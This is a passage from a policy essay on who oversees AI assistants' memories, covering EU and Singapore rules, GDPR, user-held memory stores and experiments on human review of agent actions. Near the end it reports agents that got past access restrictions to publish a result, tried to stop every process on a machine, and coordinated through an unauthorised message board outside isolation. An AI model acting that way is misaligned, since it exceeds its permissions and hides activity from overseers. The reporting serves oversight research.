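- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

An overseer with these powers could have refused the month-five payment or stopped the assistant, much as a Microsoft sponsor can. Article 14 does not expressly give the overseer power to read or correct the supplier note. The power to read it might be implied, since someone who cannot see an assistant's memories will struggle to detect an anomaly caused by one.

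An implied power to correct is harder to find. An overseer may reverse an "output", which under the Act includes content that can influence a physical or virtual environment. A lawyer could argue that the supplier note was an output because the assistant produced it and it influenced a later payment. But the Act's examples, such as recommendations and decisions, suggest that legislators meant what a system delivers to others.

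Providers of high-risk assistants could use their instructions for use to settle whether deployers have to review the assistant's memory, because deployers must follow those instructions and monitor the system on the basis of them. If a provider told its customers to review new memories every week, they would have to organise that review. A company whose instructions mentioned only outputs could probably comply without ever opening the memory store.

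The European Commission's text also requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. A custodian who found that a recruitment assistant had saved "applicants over 50 rarely stay" might well have to start this procedure, because correcting the note would not be enough if the assistant was likely to write another like it.

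### Whether a version history counts as a log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated edition, the logs must capture events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications and monitor the product both after its sale and in use. Legislators specified minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests keeping versions of training and reference datasets to help identify risks, but this suggestion does not concern an assistant's notes.

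The table compares these rules with a version history like the one in Managed Agents, where older versions may disappear after 30 days.

| Legal requirement | Would the version history meet it? |
|---|---|
| Automatic recording | Yes, if every change creates a version |
| Recording throughout the system's lifetime | Yes, if it covers the store from the beginning and nobody can switch it off |
| Events that help identify risks | Partly. It would show when the supplier note appeared, but not when the assistant used it |
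| Events needed to monitor operation | No. It would show what the assistant wrote, but not what it paid |
| Retention for at least six months | No, unless the company exports the older versions |

A version history would therefore probably be part of the log required for a high-risk assistant, but could not be the whole log. This interpretation is not settled law. A provider might argue, with good reason, that a supplier's postal address stored in memory is merely data the system works with, like an entry in a customer database. That argument is weak for a note that removes an approval step. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could clarify this.

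Reviewers might not be able to explain the month-five payment even with a complete log of actions. *From Agentic Harness to Evidence Harness*, a contribution to Futurium, a discussion platform hosted by the Commission, argues that reviewers need proof of both what an agent did and what information it relied on. In its example, a company lowers the threshold for human review from €50,000 to €20,000, but its agent keeps using the old figure from a summary. A log might show that a €30,000 transaction went through without review, but not why.

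The proposed remedy is to keep current facts, decisions, assumptions and contradictions in separate registers. The payments company would then record the two-approver rule as a current fact and the manager's exception as a decision about one invoice. The contribution describes this pattern as exploratory, reports no tests of it and does not claim regulatory endorsement.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been enough in the payments case, because only three months passed between the note and the payment. If the larger invoice had arrived in month nine, the company might have deleted the log of the original conversation while the note was still in use. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for an assistant with memory should arguably be at least as long as the memory is kept.

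A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control. A company that builds a high-risk assistant on another firm's platform should therefore decide early who will hold the memory versions. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The company could use this agreement to secure a longer history.

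### Two people for one identification

The Act comes closest to separation of duties in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must record who they were, when the system was used, which database it searched and what input produced the match.

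The rule is very narrow. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that recognises its owner's face. It also doesn't cover other high-risk uses, so an employer could reject an applicant on an assistant's recommendation without a second person's approval. Even remote identification is exempt when used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These exemptions cover many of the situations in which a wrong match could lead to someone's detention.

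The rule is also weaker than full separation of duties. Both people check the same match before anyone acts on it, and nobody has to review their decision afterwards. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act, allows one of them to be the system's operator.

The payments company could still adapt the rule to memories that loosen an approval requirement. Two people would separately compare each proposed memory with the original instruction, and the version history would record both names. The finance manager could propose an exemption but could not put it into force alone. An auditor who found only one name would know that someone had skipped a check. But the Act requires two people for only one kind of high-risk decision, so it offers little support for applying the procedure to every memory.

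### The data protection officer's independence

A custodian may have to correct a powerful colleague. At the payments company, the accounts payable supervisor might need to remove an exception made by the finance manager, perhaps her own boss. The AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have authority and support, but it does not specifically protect them from dismissal for using that authority.

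The data protection officer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a stronger model of independence. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details and give them access to personal data and the operations that use it. It may not tell them how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing that work. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

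Data protection officers advise their organisation, monitor its compliance and deal with the regulator, while the organisation makes the decisions and remains responsible for them. Officers can have other duties, provided these create no conflict of interests. An officer who decided which personal data an assistant should remember would probably have such a conflict, because they would later have to assess their own decisions.

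This makes a data protection officer a poor choice as custodian but a good model for whoever checks the custodian. The payments company could give its internal auditor similar protection, read access to the memory store and its history, and the right to report directly to the board, but no power to edit entries. The company would have to create this role itself, because a data protection officer's remit is personal data, which a note about a supplier's invoices might not contain. It also might not be legally required to have such an officer.

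### Erasing personal data and keeping evidence

An auditor needs old records, but the GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased in certain circumstances. In the payments case, saving the reason for the exception would mean saving health data about the approver who was ill, and the GDPR gives such data special protection.

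The AI Act leaves part of this conflict unresolved. Its six-month minimum for logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The Omnibus also keeps the general principle that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from some specific exceptions. Yet the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or for legal claims. Each law therefore allows exceptions based on the other, and it isn't obvious which should prevail when an employee asks a company to erase a detail from a log that the company must keep.

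On one reasonable interpretation, the company may keep the detail in the log for as long as it is needed there, but should remove it from the assistant's working memory and any unnecessary copies. The company would need to justify keeping each kind of data. It could not keep an entire memory store indefinitely just because some of it might be useful in an investigation.

The Omnibus has made the Commission's AI Office the sole regulator for many assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order the companies it supervises to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. If such an order covered stored memories, a provider might have to keep an entry that a user had deleted. The payments company, as an independent customer of such a provider, would normally remain under its national regulator.

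Careful writing can avoid some of these conflicts. The entry "One approver absent until 14 March" contains the information a custodian needs without mentioning illness, and its date suggests when the exception should end. If someone has already saved the medical detail, the company can redact it, but the custodian should first note which payments relied on the entry.

### Singapore's framework for agents

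Singapore has issued guidance specifically for AI agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework, which a minister announced on 22 January 2026. The framework's four steps are to assess risks and limit agents' powers, ensure human accountability at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and promote responsible use through transparency and training. IMDA announced an updated version on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, calls the framework a "living document" and invites organisations to submit case studies.

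Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* summarises the framework's recommendations on human responsibility. Organisations should assign duties to decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and use contracts to settle duties with outside companies. They should also define when a person must approve an agent's action, and account for automation bias. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user.

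This is more specific than the AI Act about how to divide the work within a company, but it could still leave nobody to explain the supplier note. The product team might think the note is the finance department's responsibility, and the cybersecurity team might see no attack. If an agent were linked to a supervising agent, that link would lead to a responsible person only if a person supervised the second agent.

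Mondaq's summary describes memory as a security risk and says organisations should look for ways an attacker could poison an agent's memory by planting false or harmful entries in it. Nobody attacked the payments assistant, so a search for malicious entries might have missed the note. The advice on approval points would have been more useful. If the company had required a person's approval for every large payment and enforced this in its banking software, the assistant could not have released the month-five payment alone, whatever its memory contained.

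## The Human Context Protocol and memory held outside the AI provider

Most assistants keep their memories with the company that runs them, so a person who changes assistants may have to explain everything again. In March 2026, a workshop organised by Stanford University and several partners proposed keeping these memories in a separate store. The user would control the store, and assistants from any company could request parts of it.

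The workshop's report is Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026). HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, organised the workshop with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The report also carries the name of Slalom, a consulting firm. It does not identify the participants or who paid for the workshop. The source of funding is relevant because AWS sells the kind of storage such a system might use.

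The proposal relies on the Human Context Protocol, a set of rules that would let assistants and memory systems from different makers exchange information. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for people to state their preferences in ordinary language, move them between services and share them selectively.

### How an assistant would request a memory

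In Stanford HAI's design, the store contains readable entries, each marked with its date, source, category and confidence level. Assistants can't open the store directly, so they send requests to a permission service, which checks that the assistant holds a valid access token for that category of information. A "context router" then selects the entries the task needs and removes unrelated details. An append-only log records who read or changed each entry, and when.

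Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes three tools that a server would offer the assistant. One shows how the information is organised, another searches it, and the third updates it.

Stanford HAI gives the example of Ethan, a child whose family moves to a new state. His new clinic uses a different records system from his old one, so his parent authorises the new clinic to read only his vaccination data. If the clinic used an AI assistant, the assistant would look up how the data is organised, search for vaccinations and present its token. The router would return Ethan's vaccinations and withhold the rest of his health record. The clinic would learn that he needs a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough in August 2026. After giving the booster, the clinic could add it to the record, and the parent could withdraw the clinic's access at any time.

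The sample record mistakenly gives the date of Ethan's last flu vaccination as 12 October 2026, although the record was last updated on 2 February and the report came out in March. This is presumably a typing error, but the record has the status "confirmed" and lists a licensed clinic as its source. Software could easily reject a future date, but catching a wrong date in the past would be harder and might depend on the parent's memory or the old clinic's files.

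Stanford HAI wants the system to separate what users state from what a model infers, and to keep the inferences visible and correctable. The report has no workplace example, but if the payments company kept its assistant's memory in such a store, the supplier note would be labeled as an inference, much as it would be in one of Aster's proposals.

In month five, the assistant requests the context it needs to pay the new invoice. Its token covers supplier payments, so the router returns both the two-approver rule and the supplier note. The label would stop the payment only if the assistant or the banking software required more than an inference to waive an approval. If the company later withdrew the assistant's access, further requests would fail, but the assistant might keep the text it had already received.

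### What the report specifies and what it leaves open

| Question | Specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the memory? | In a store of readable entries, separate from the assistants that use it | Which device or organisation holds it |
| How do users grant permission? | By category, either temporarily or persistently | Whether the usual unit should be a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session |
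| How do they withdraw it? | They can revoke access at any time | How the withdrawal reaches other tools and institutions |
| Who corrects errors? | Users can correct what a model has inferred | Who must repair an error that has spread to other services |
| Who runs the infrastructure? | No operator | Who pays for it, maintains it and answers for failures |

Stanford HAI prefers that the software managing the memory run on the user's device or somewhere else the user controls. Most existing memory systems use an outside company's model to summarise and filter entries, so that company receives the sensitive text. The Stanford report suggests using small local models for sensitive work and a larger model only with the user's explicit permission, but the small models need further training for this. Until then, the AI provider could still process much of the user's memory even if it were stored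 elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says a reference implementation that other developers could build from is still an aim. The lab's *Portable Memory*, a related project to develop the public infrastructure, is still inviting suggestions. Workshop participants wanted open standards first, and the report recommends trials in education, health and workforce services. It also suggests that conversations with AI might deserve legal protection similar to that given to conversations between lawyers and their clients.

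Earlier personal data stores give some reason for caution. Solid, for example, lets people keep their data in "pods" and withdraw permission to read it. Its use was limited, according to Stanford HAI, because pods were hard to host and there were too few mature applications. The institute expects language models to help, because users can express and update preferences in ordinary sentences. This could make the store easier to use, but it doesn't give dominant AI companies a reason to connect to it, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that those companies benefit from keeping memories where they are.

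### The case for the user as custodian

*We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) argues that users should have more control over what assistants remember because they know things about their own lives that no employee of an AI company could check. Most people can also understand an assistant's memory, because they can read a sentence about themselves and judge whether it is true.

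*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) gives another reason. A personal assistant most needs information about goals, habits, health and finances, which people are least willing to place in services they can't inspect. They might share it if they controlled the store that held it.

User control would also make it easier to leave a provider. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, compare an assistant's memory to what a personal assistant learns over years of working for someone. The prospect of losing that knowledge could deter people from switching to a better product. But copying the text might not preserve its meaning. One agent's note that a user likes emails that get to the point quickly might become "ignores email niceties" in another. The supplier note could also change during the transfer, even if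 someone had already corrected it.

Joshi particularly wants users to be able to separate memories by purpose, for example by telling an assistant to use health conversations only when asked for health advice, and never for work. Otherwise, an assistant drafting a work email might draw on a private medical conversation and reveal the user's disability to their employer. When Joshi wrote in July 2025, some assistants let users turn memory off entirely, but none of those Joshi discussed could reliably keep subjects apart. The category permissions in Stanford HAI's design are meant to provide this control.

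Separation can also cause harm. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later asks it to order lunch. The agent orders a spring roll with peanut sauce. A permission system could cause the same mistake without deleting anything if it classed the allergy as health information and lunch as shopping. A strict boundary makes sense for a diagnosis that has no bearing on work, but the assistant should have access to information about an allergy whenever it orders food.

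### Time, shared memory and evidence of harm

Someone has to set and update these permissions. Frazier and Joseph consider an agent that asks after each prompt what it may remember, for how long and why. They expect many people to give up on the agent or agree to everything, as they do with website cookies. Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) supports user-controlled AI, but includes new skills among the requirements and leaves the effects on users for future research.

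Even an attentive user may not be able to tell whether a correction has worked. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time. The instruction appeared several times in its list of memories, but the assistant still didn't follow it reliably. Users therefore need sensible defaults and a way to test changes, as well as permission to make them. For people with little time, a store that shared nothing sensitive by default would be safer than one that constantly asked what it could share.

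In a workplace, it is also unclear who the user is. In the payments case, the two-approver rule belongs to the company, the manager's preferred writing style concerns only her, and the other approver's illness is private to that person. If the manager controlled the whole store, she could take the company's rules with her when she left, or delete the note that explained the payment. A company with full control could read personal details its staff never meant to share with it.

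*Who Remembers What?* (2026) divides memory more finely, testing a system with one memory shared by everyone and separate memories for each user, each agent, and each pairing of a user with an agent. The system may store private personal information only in its owner's memory or in the memory the owner shares with one agent, and it may not store issued identifiers anywhere. To look for leaks, the researchers plant facts while users carry out tasks, then search for those facts in the memory store and in what the system delivers to other users.

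This separation would help keep the approver's illness private, but it wouldn't settle every dispute. Frazier and Joseph ask what should happen if a colleague adds "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails" to Jonathan's memory without his knowledge. They also warn that transferring personal preferences to a new employer's assistant could leak the old employer's secrets. A company should control its shared rules and appoint a custodian for them, while employees keep their personal preferences in their own memories. People also need a way to object to entries about them in someone else's memory.

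The case for user control is weakest when a memory is evidence of harm to someone else. Suppose a man uses an assistant to track his former partner's movements, then deletes its memories when she goes to the police. Stanford HAI's design would log the deletion, but if the log and the store were both on his computer, he could presumably destroy them together. Most users have ordinary reasons to delete private information, and keeping everything just in case would expose them all to leaks. A better safeguard would be a narrow duty to preserve relevant entries after a credible complaint, with someone other than the user holding the copy.

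### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far such a duty can extend when a court imposes it on a company. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything. She also asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

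In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", after finding that it had still not said whether it would do so without an order. The order applied from that day onwards, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. It therefore took priority over erasure rights, such as those in Europe, for as long as it covered the users who held them.

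Judge Wang was concerned that users might delete evidence. At the January hearing, she imagined someone who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the conversations. She returned to this example on 16 May, when she refused to reconsider the preservation order. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected another challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright. His inference was about users in general, and the order affected a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

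OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), described the order as a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. At a hearing in May, the magistrate judge had repeatedly explained that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

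Whether the order applied depended on the product. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans as affected, along with most use of its API. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose "zero data retention" agreements meant OpenAI never stored their conversations. OpenAI could therefore have had to keep the deleted chats of a small company on the Team plan, but not those of a larger company on the Enterprise plan.

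The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) sets out what remained:

- OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
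- It also had to keep preserving new data from accounts linked to a list of web domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

That month, OpenAI said it still held limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

A separate dispute concerned 20 million conversations that OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only some of it, but in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order to give the publishers the whole anonymised sample (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

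Moreno (2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*) reported in July that the publishers had asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools. OpenAI denied in August that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

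If users had kept their assistants' memories on their own devices, the order would not have covered those files. But any memory that ChatGPT repeated in a reply would have entered OpenAI's logs. A court can also issue an order to a company that hosts a user's store, or to a user who is a party to the case. Zero data retention offered the strongest protection in this case because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. But it would also leave the payments company without an OpenAI transcript of what the finance manager said in month two.

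### Trustees and information fiduciaries

OpenAI opposed the order on its users' behalf, but as the defendant it also had an interest in limiting what the publishers could find. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to put the interests of the person they serve first. A fiduciary who held users' memories could make routine decisions for them, without leaving those decisions to a company that profits from the data.

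The legal scholar Jack Balkin developed this idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about people who depend on them and can't easily check their work, so the law gives them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argues that many online companies have a similar relationship with their users and should have similar duties. These would be narrower than a doctor's, because users expect the companies to make money from data. An AI provider might be allowed to use memories to improve its service, for example, but not to exploit a remembered anxiety to sell the user something.

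Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such a company would have divided loyalties, because its directors already owe duties to shareholders and its profits may depend on using data in ways that harm users. They also fear that a modest duty would make the business model look respectable and distract from stronger remedies, such as reducing the companies' market power. Directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a precise ban on particular uses of memory could work, but the company could much more easily interpret a general promise of loyalty in its own favour.

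Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence avoid much of this conflict by separating the trustee from the company that collects the data. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), they propose that people pool their legal rights over their data in a trust. An independent trustee with a fiduciary duty to the members would exercise those rights for them. People could choose between trusts with different policies, such as one that supports medical research or one that shares as little data as possible. A trust for AI memories could set the permissions, negotiate with providers and oppose excessive demands for data.

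People may not be able to put these rights into a trust. European data protection rights belong to the individual, who can't simply sign them away, and trust law differs greatly between countries. A trustee would save members little time if each of them had to authorise every important request. If it could act alone, members would need to monitor it, and most would know no more about its work than they now know about their AI provider's. A trustee for thousands of people also couldn't tell whether a note about one person's preferences was true, so users would still have to correct their assistants' memories themselves.

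*Loyal Agents*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports research project that includes the Human Context Protocol, aims to make the assistant itself loyal by developing agents that act in the user's best interests. This is a goal for software and does not by itself create a legal duty for anyone. Loyalty to the user also needs limits, whether it comes from software or a trustee. The man who followed his former partner would want his custodian to delete the evidence, so the custodian's duty to preserve it would have to override any duty to him.

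## OpenAI's long-running agents and the limits of human review

Anyone who looks after an assistant's memory, whether a user, a trustee or an employer, has to keep up with what the assistant does. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble keeping up with one of its own models, which could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited number of its own projects use the model, saw behaviour that its tests had not revealed, and paused access.

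In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post theirs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the restrictions on outside access to publish its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

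OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember better kept their behaviour closer to what users wanted. As Joshi found with ChatGPT, an assistant may not follow an instruction that is still on record.

### From single actions to whole sequences

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that this was no longer enough for a model that works for hours or days, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would have refused.

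The company therefore built a monitor that checks the whole sequence so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks more closely and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

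In the payments case, this kind of monitor could detect that the assistant had opened the supplier note and then released the money without a second approval. But the relevant sequence began in month two. If the monitor had only the month-five session, the assistant would appear to be following its notes correctly. To detect the error, the monitor would also need the original conversation, or at least a reliable record of where the note came from.

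The published evidence for the monitor is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. The company gives no figures, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. That attempt failed only because the command timed out, and an outside reviewer might have rated it more severely. OpenAI restored limited access and said on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

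### A message board outside the approved stores

That statement was about the model's internal deployment. Earlier in July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

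The board contained findings, requests and assignments, so agents that started later could continue work that others had begun. It therefore worked much like a shared memory store. A custodian could have read every entry in a complete inventory of approved memory without learning anything about the board. The agents also used other, less important boards.

An ordinary company could have a milder version of this problem. Two assistants might leave notes for each other in the comments of a shared spreadsheet without anyone having decided to use it as a memory store. So the custodian needs a list of every place where one session can write something that another can read, and someone in IT should compare that list with where the assistants have actually written.

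METR also struggled with the amount of material. Three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, as well as the messages, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Most custodians will have less to read, but also less time and help.

### How carefully people approve requests

The best-documented case of people reviewing large numbers of an agent's actions is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when they see a larger piece of work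 at once.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, although the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

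The company gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides whether each action may proceed. The classifier blocked 89 per cent, including 800 commands that testers had approved. The testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. On these figures, using both checks would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, slightly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published this study to support making the classifier the default, and its testers had little to lose in someone else's practice environment. A supervisor protecting her own company's bank account may well read more carefully. Still, the experiment was large, and human review did very poorly in it.

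Approval fatigue also leads users to grant lasting permissions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without an approval request. A custodian would have to review those rules too, because they stay in effect long after users create them.

Independent experiments found that people did better, but still missed a lot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoice data. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

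Participants who saw an ordinary approval request let through 55.0 per cent of the violations. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps let through 32.5 per cent. A third group saw the same information with the relevant steps linked to the result of the pending action, and let through 24.2 per cent. The extra information fairly clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether linking the steps helped further, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95 per cent interval that included zero. Neither of the displays with extra information worked especially well for violations that depended on several earlier steps, and participants in each group let through 7 of 30.

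In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones.

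### Confidence, expertise and effort

People often don't know when they have reviewed something badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the visible checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so time spent was a better guide to careful work than confidence.

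Vigilance also faded quickly. Immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small and come from different tasks, but a custodian who reads hundreds of harmless entries between bad ones faces a much longer gap.

The seven advanced programmers caught 57.1 per cent of the faults, and the six beginners caught 16.7 per cent. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of reviewing an assistant's memory, the payments company should prefer a custodian who understands invoices to one who is merely comfortable with AI.

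Part of the problem is automation bias, which the AI Act expects overseers to guard against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A review screen that lets people approve an entry with one click but makes them fill in six fields to correct it would therefore encourage them to approve errors.

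Better displays can help reviewers but can also make them overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer.

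### How reviewing memories differs

None of these experiments involved reviewing an assistant's memories. A custodian's work is similar in some ways, since it also means reading a long series of short, mostly harmless items and deciding whether to accept each one. But a Claude Code user has to answer before the work can continue, whereas a custodian can review at a quiet time, which should reduce the pressure to click "approve".

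In other respects, memories are harder to judge than commands, because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but a false memory can look like any other fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stored memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the proposals that ended up in memory without the user ever acknowledging them, 86 to 100 per cent were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. When a stored proposal had originally come with limits on its scope, OpenJarvis kept those limits in only 4 to 11 per cent of cases.

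The supplier note lost its limit in the same way, so a reviewer who reads only the note has no reason to object. To find the limit, the reviewer would have to open the month-two conversation, much as the participants with the full log did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) also points out that products that let users see a memory store show its contents at one moment, but not what the system has discarded or whether later events reinforced an entry.

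### A day's memories from forty assistants

Suppose the payments company now runs forty assistants, and each writes 25 memory entries a day, about half as many as Springdrift's agent. At 30 seconds an entry, one person would need 8 hours and 20 minutes, without breaks, to review each day's 1,000 entries.

Thirty seconds may also be too short. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary request and 38.6 seconds with the full log. At 38.6 seconds each, a day's entries would take 10 hours and 43 minutes to review.

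The company could have the custodian read a random 10 per cent, which would take 50 minutes. If the custodian recognises 80 per cent of the harmful entries they read, the chance of catching a given harmful entry is:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8 per cent

A random sample can give the company a rough idea of how many bad entries its assistants write, but it will probably miss any particular one. Each day's sample comes only from that day's entries, so an entry that is missed once may never be reviewed.

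Alternatively, software could look for entries that change a permission, and the custodian could review every entry it flags. If the software flags 90 per cent of permission-changing entries, the chance of catching a harmful one is:

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72 per cent

The custodian's workload depends on how many entries the software flags. If 50 of the 1,000 entries change a permission, the software correctly flags 45. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 950, that adds 19, and the custodian has 64 to review. At 30 seconds each, this takes 32 minutes. At three minutes each, which might be enough to check the original conversation, it takes 3 hours and 12 minutes.

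All of these rates are invented, and the 80 per cent is probably the most generous. The table replaces it with results from the experiments. The rows show how much depends on the reviewer, but they are not forecasts, because the tasks in the experiments differed from memory review.

| Source of the recognition rate | Harmful items recognised | Chance with a random 10% | Chance with flagged permission changes |
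|---|---|---|---|
| Invented for this example | 80% | 8% | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 76% | 8% | 68% |
| Yan, a decision on every action | 60% | 6% | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden faults in code | 39% | 4% | 35% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 14% | 1% | 12% |

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct evidence. To get that evidence, the company's internal auditor could put a few known bad entries into the review queue each month, without letting them reach the assistants, and count how many the custodian catches.

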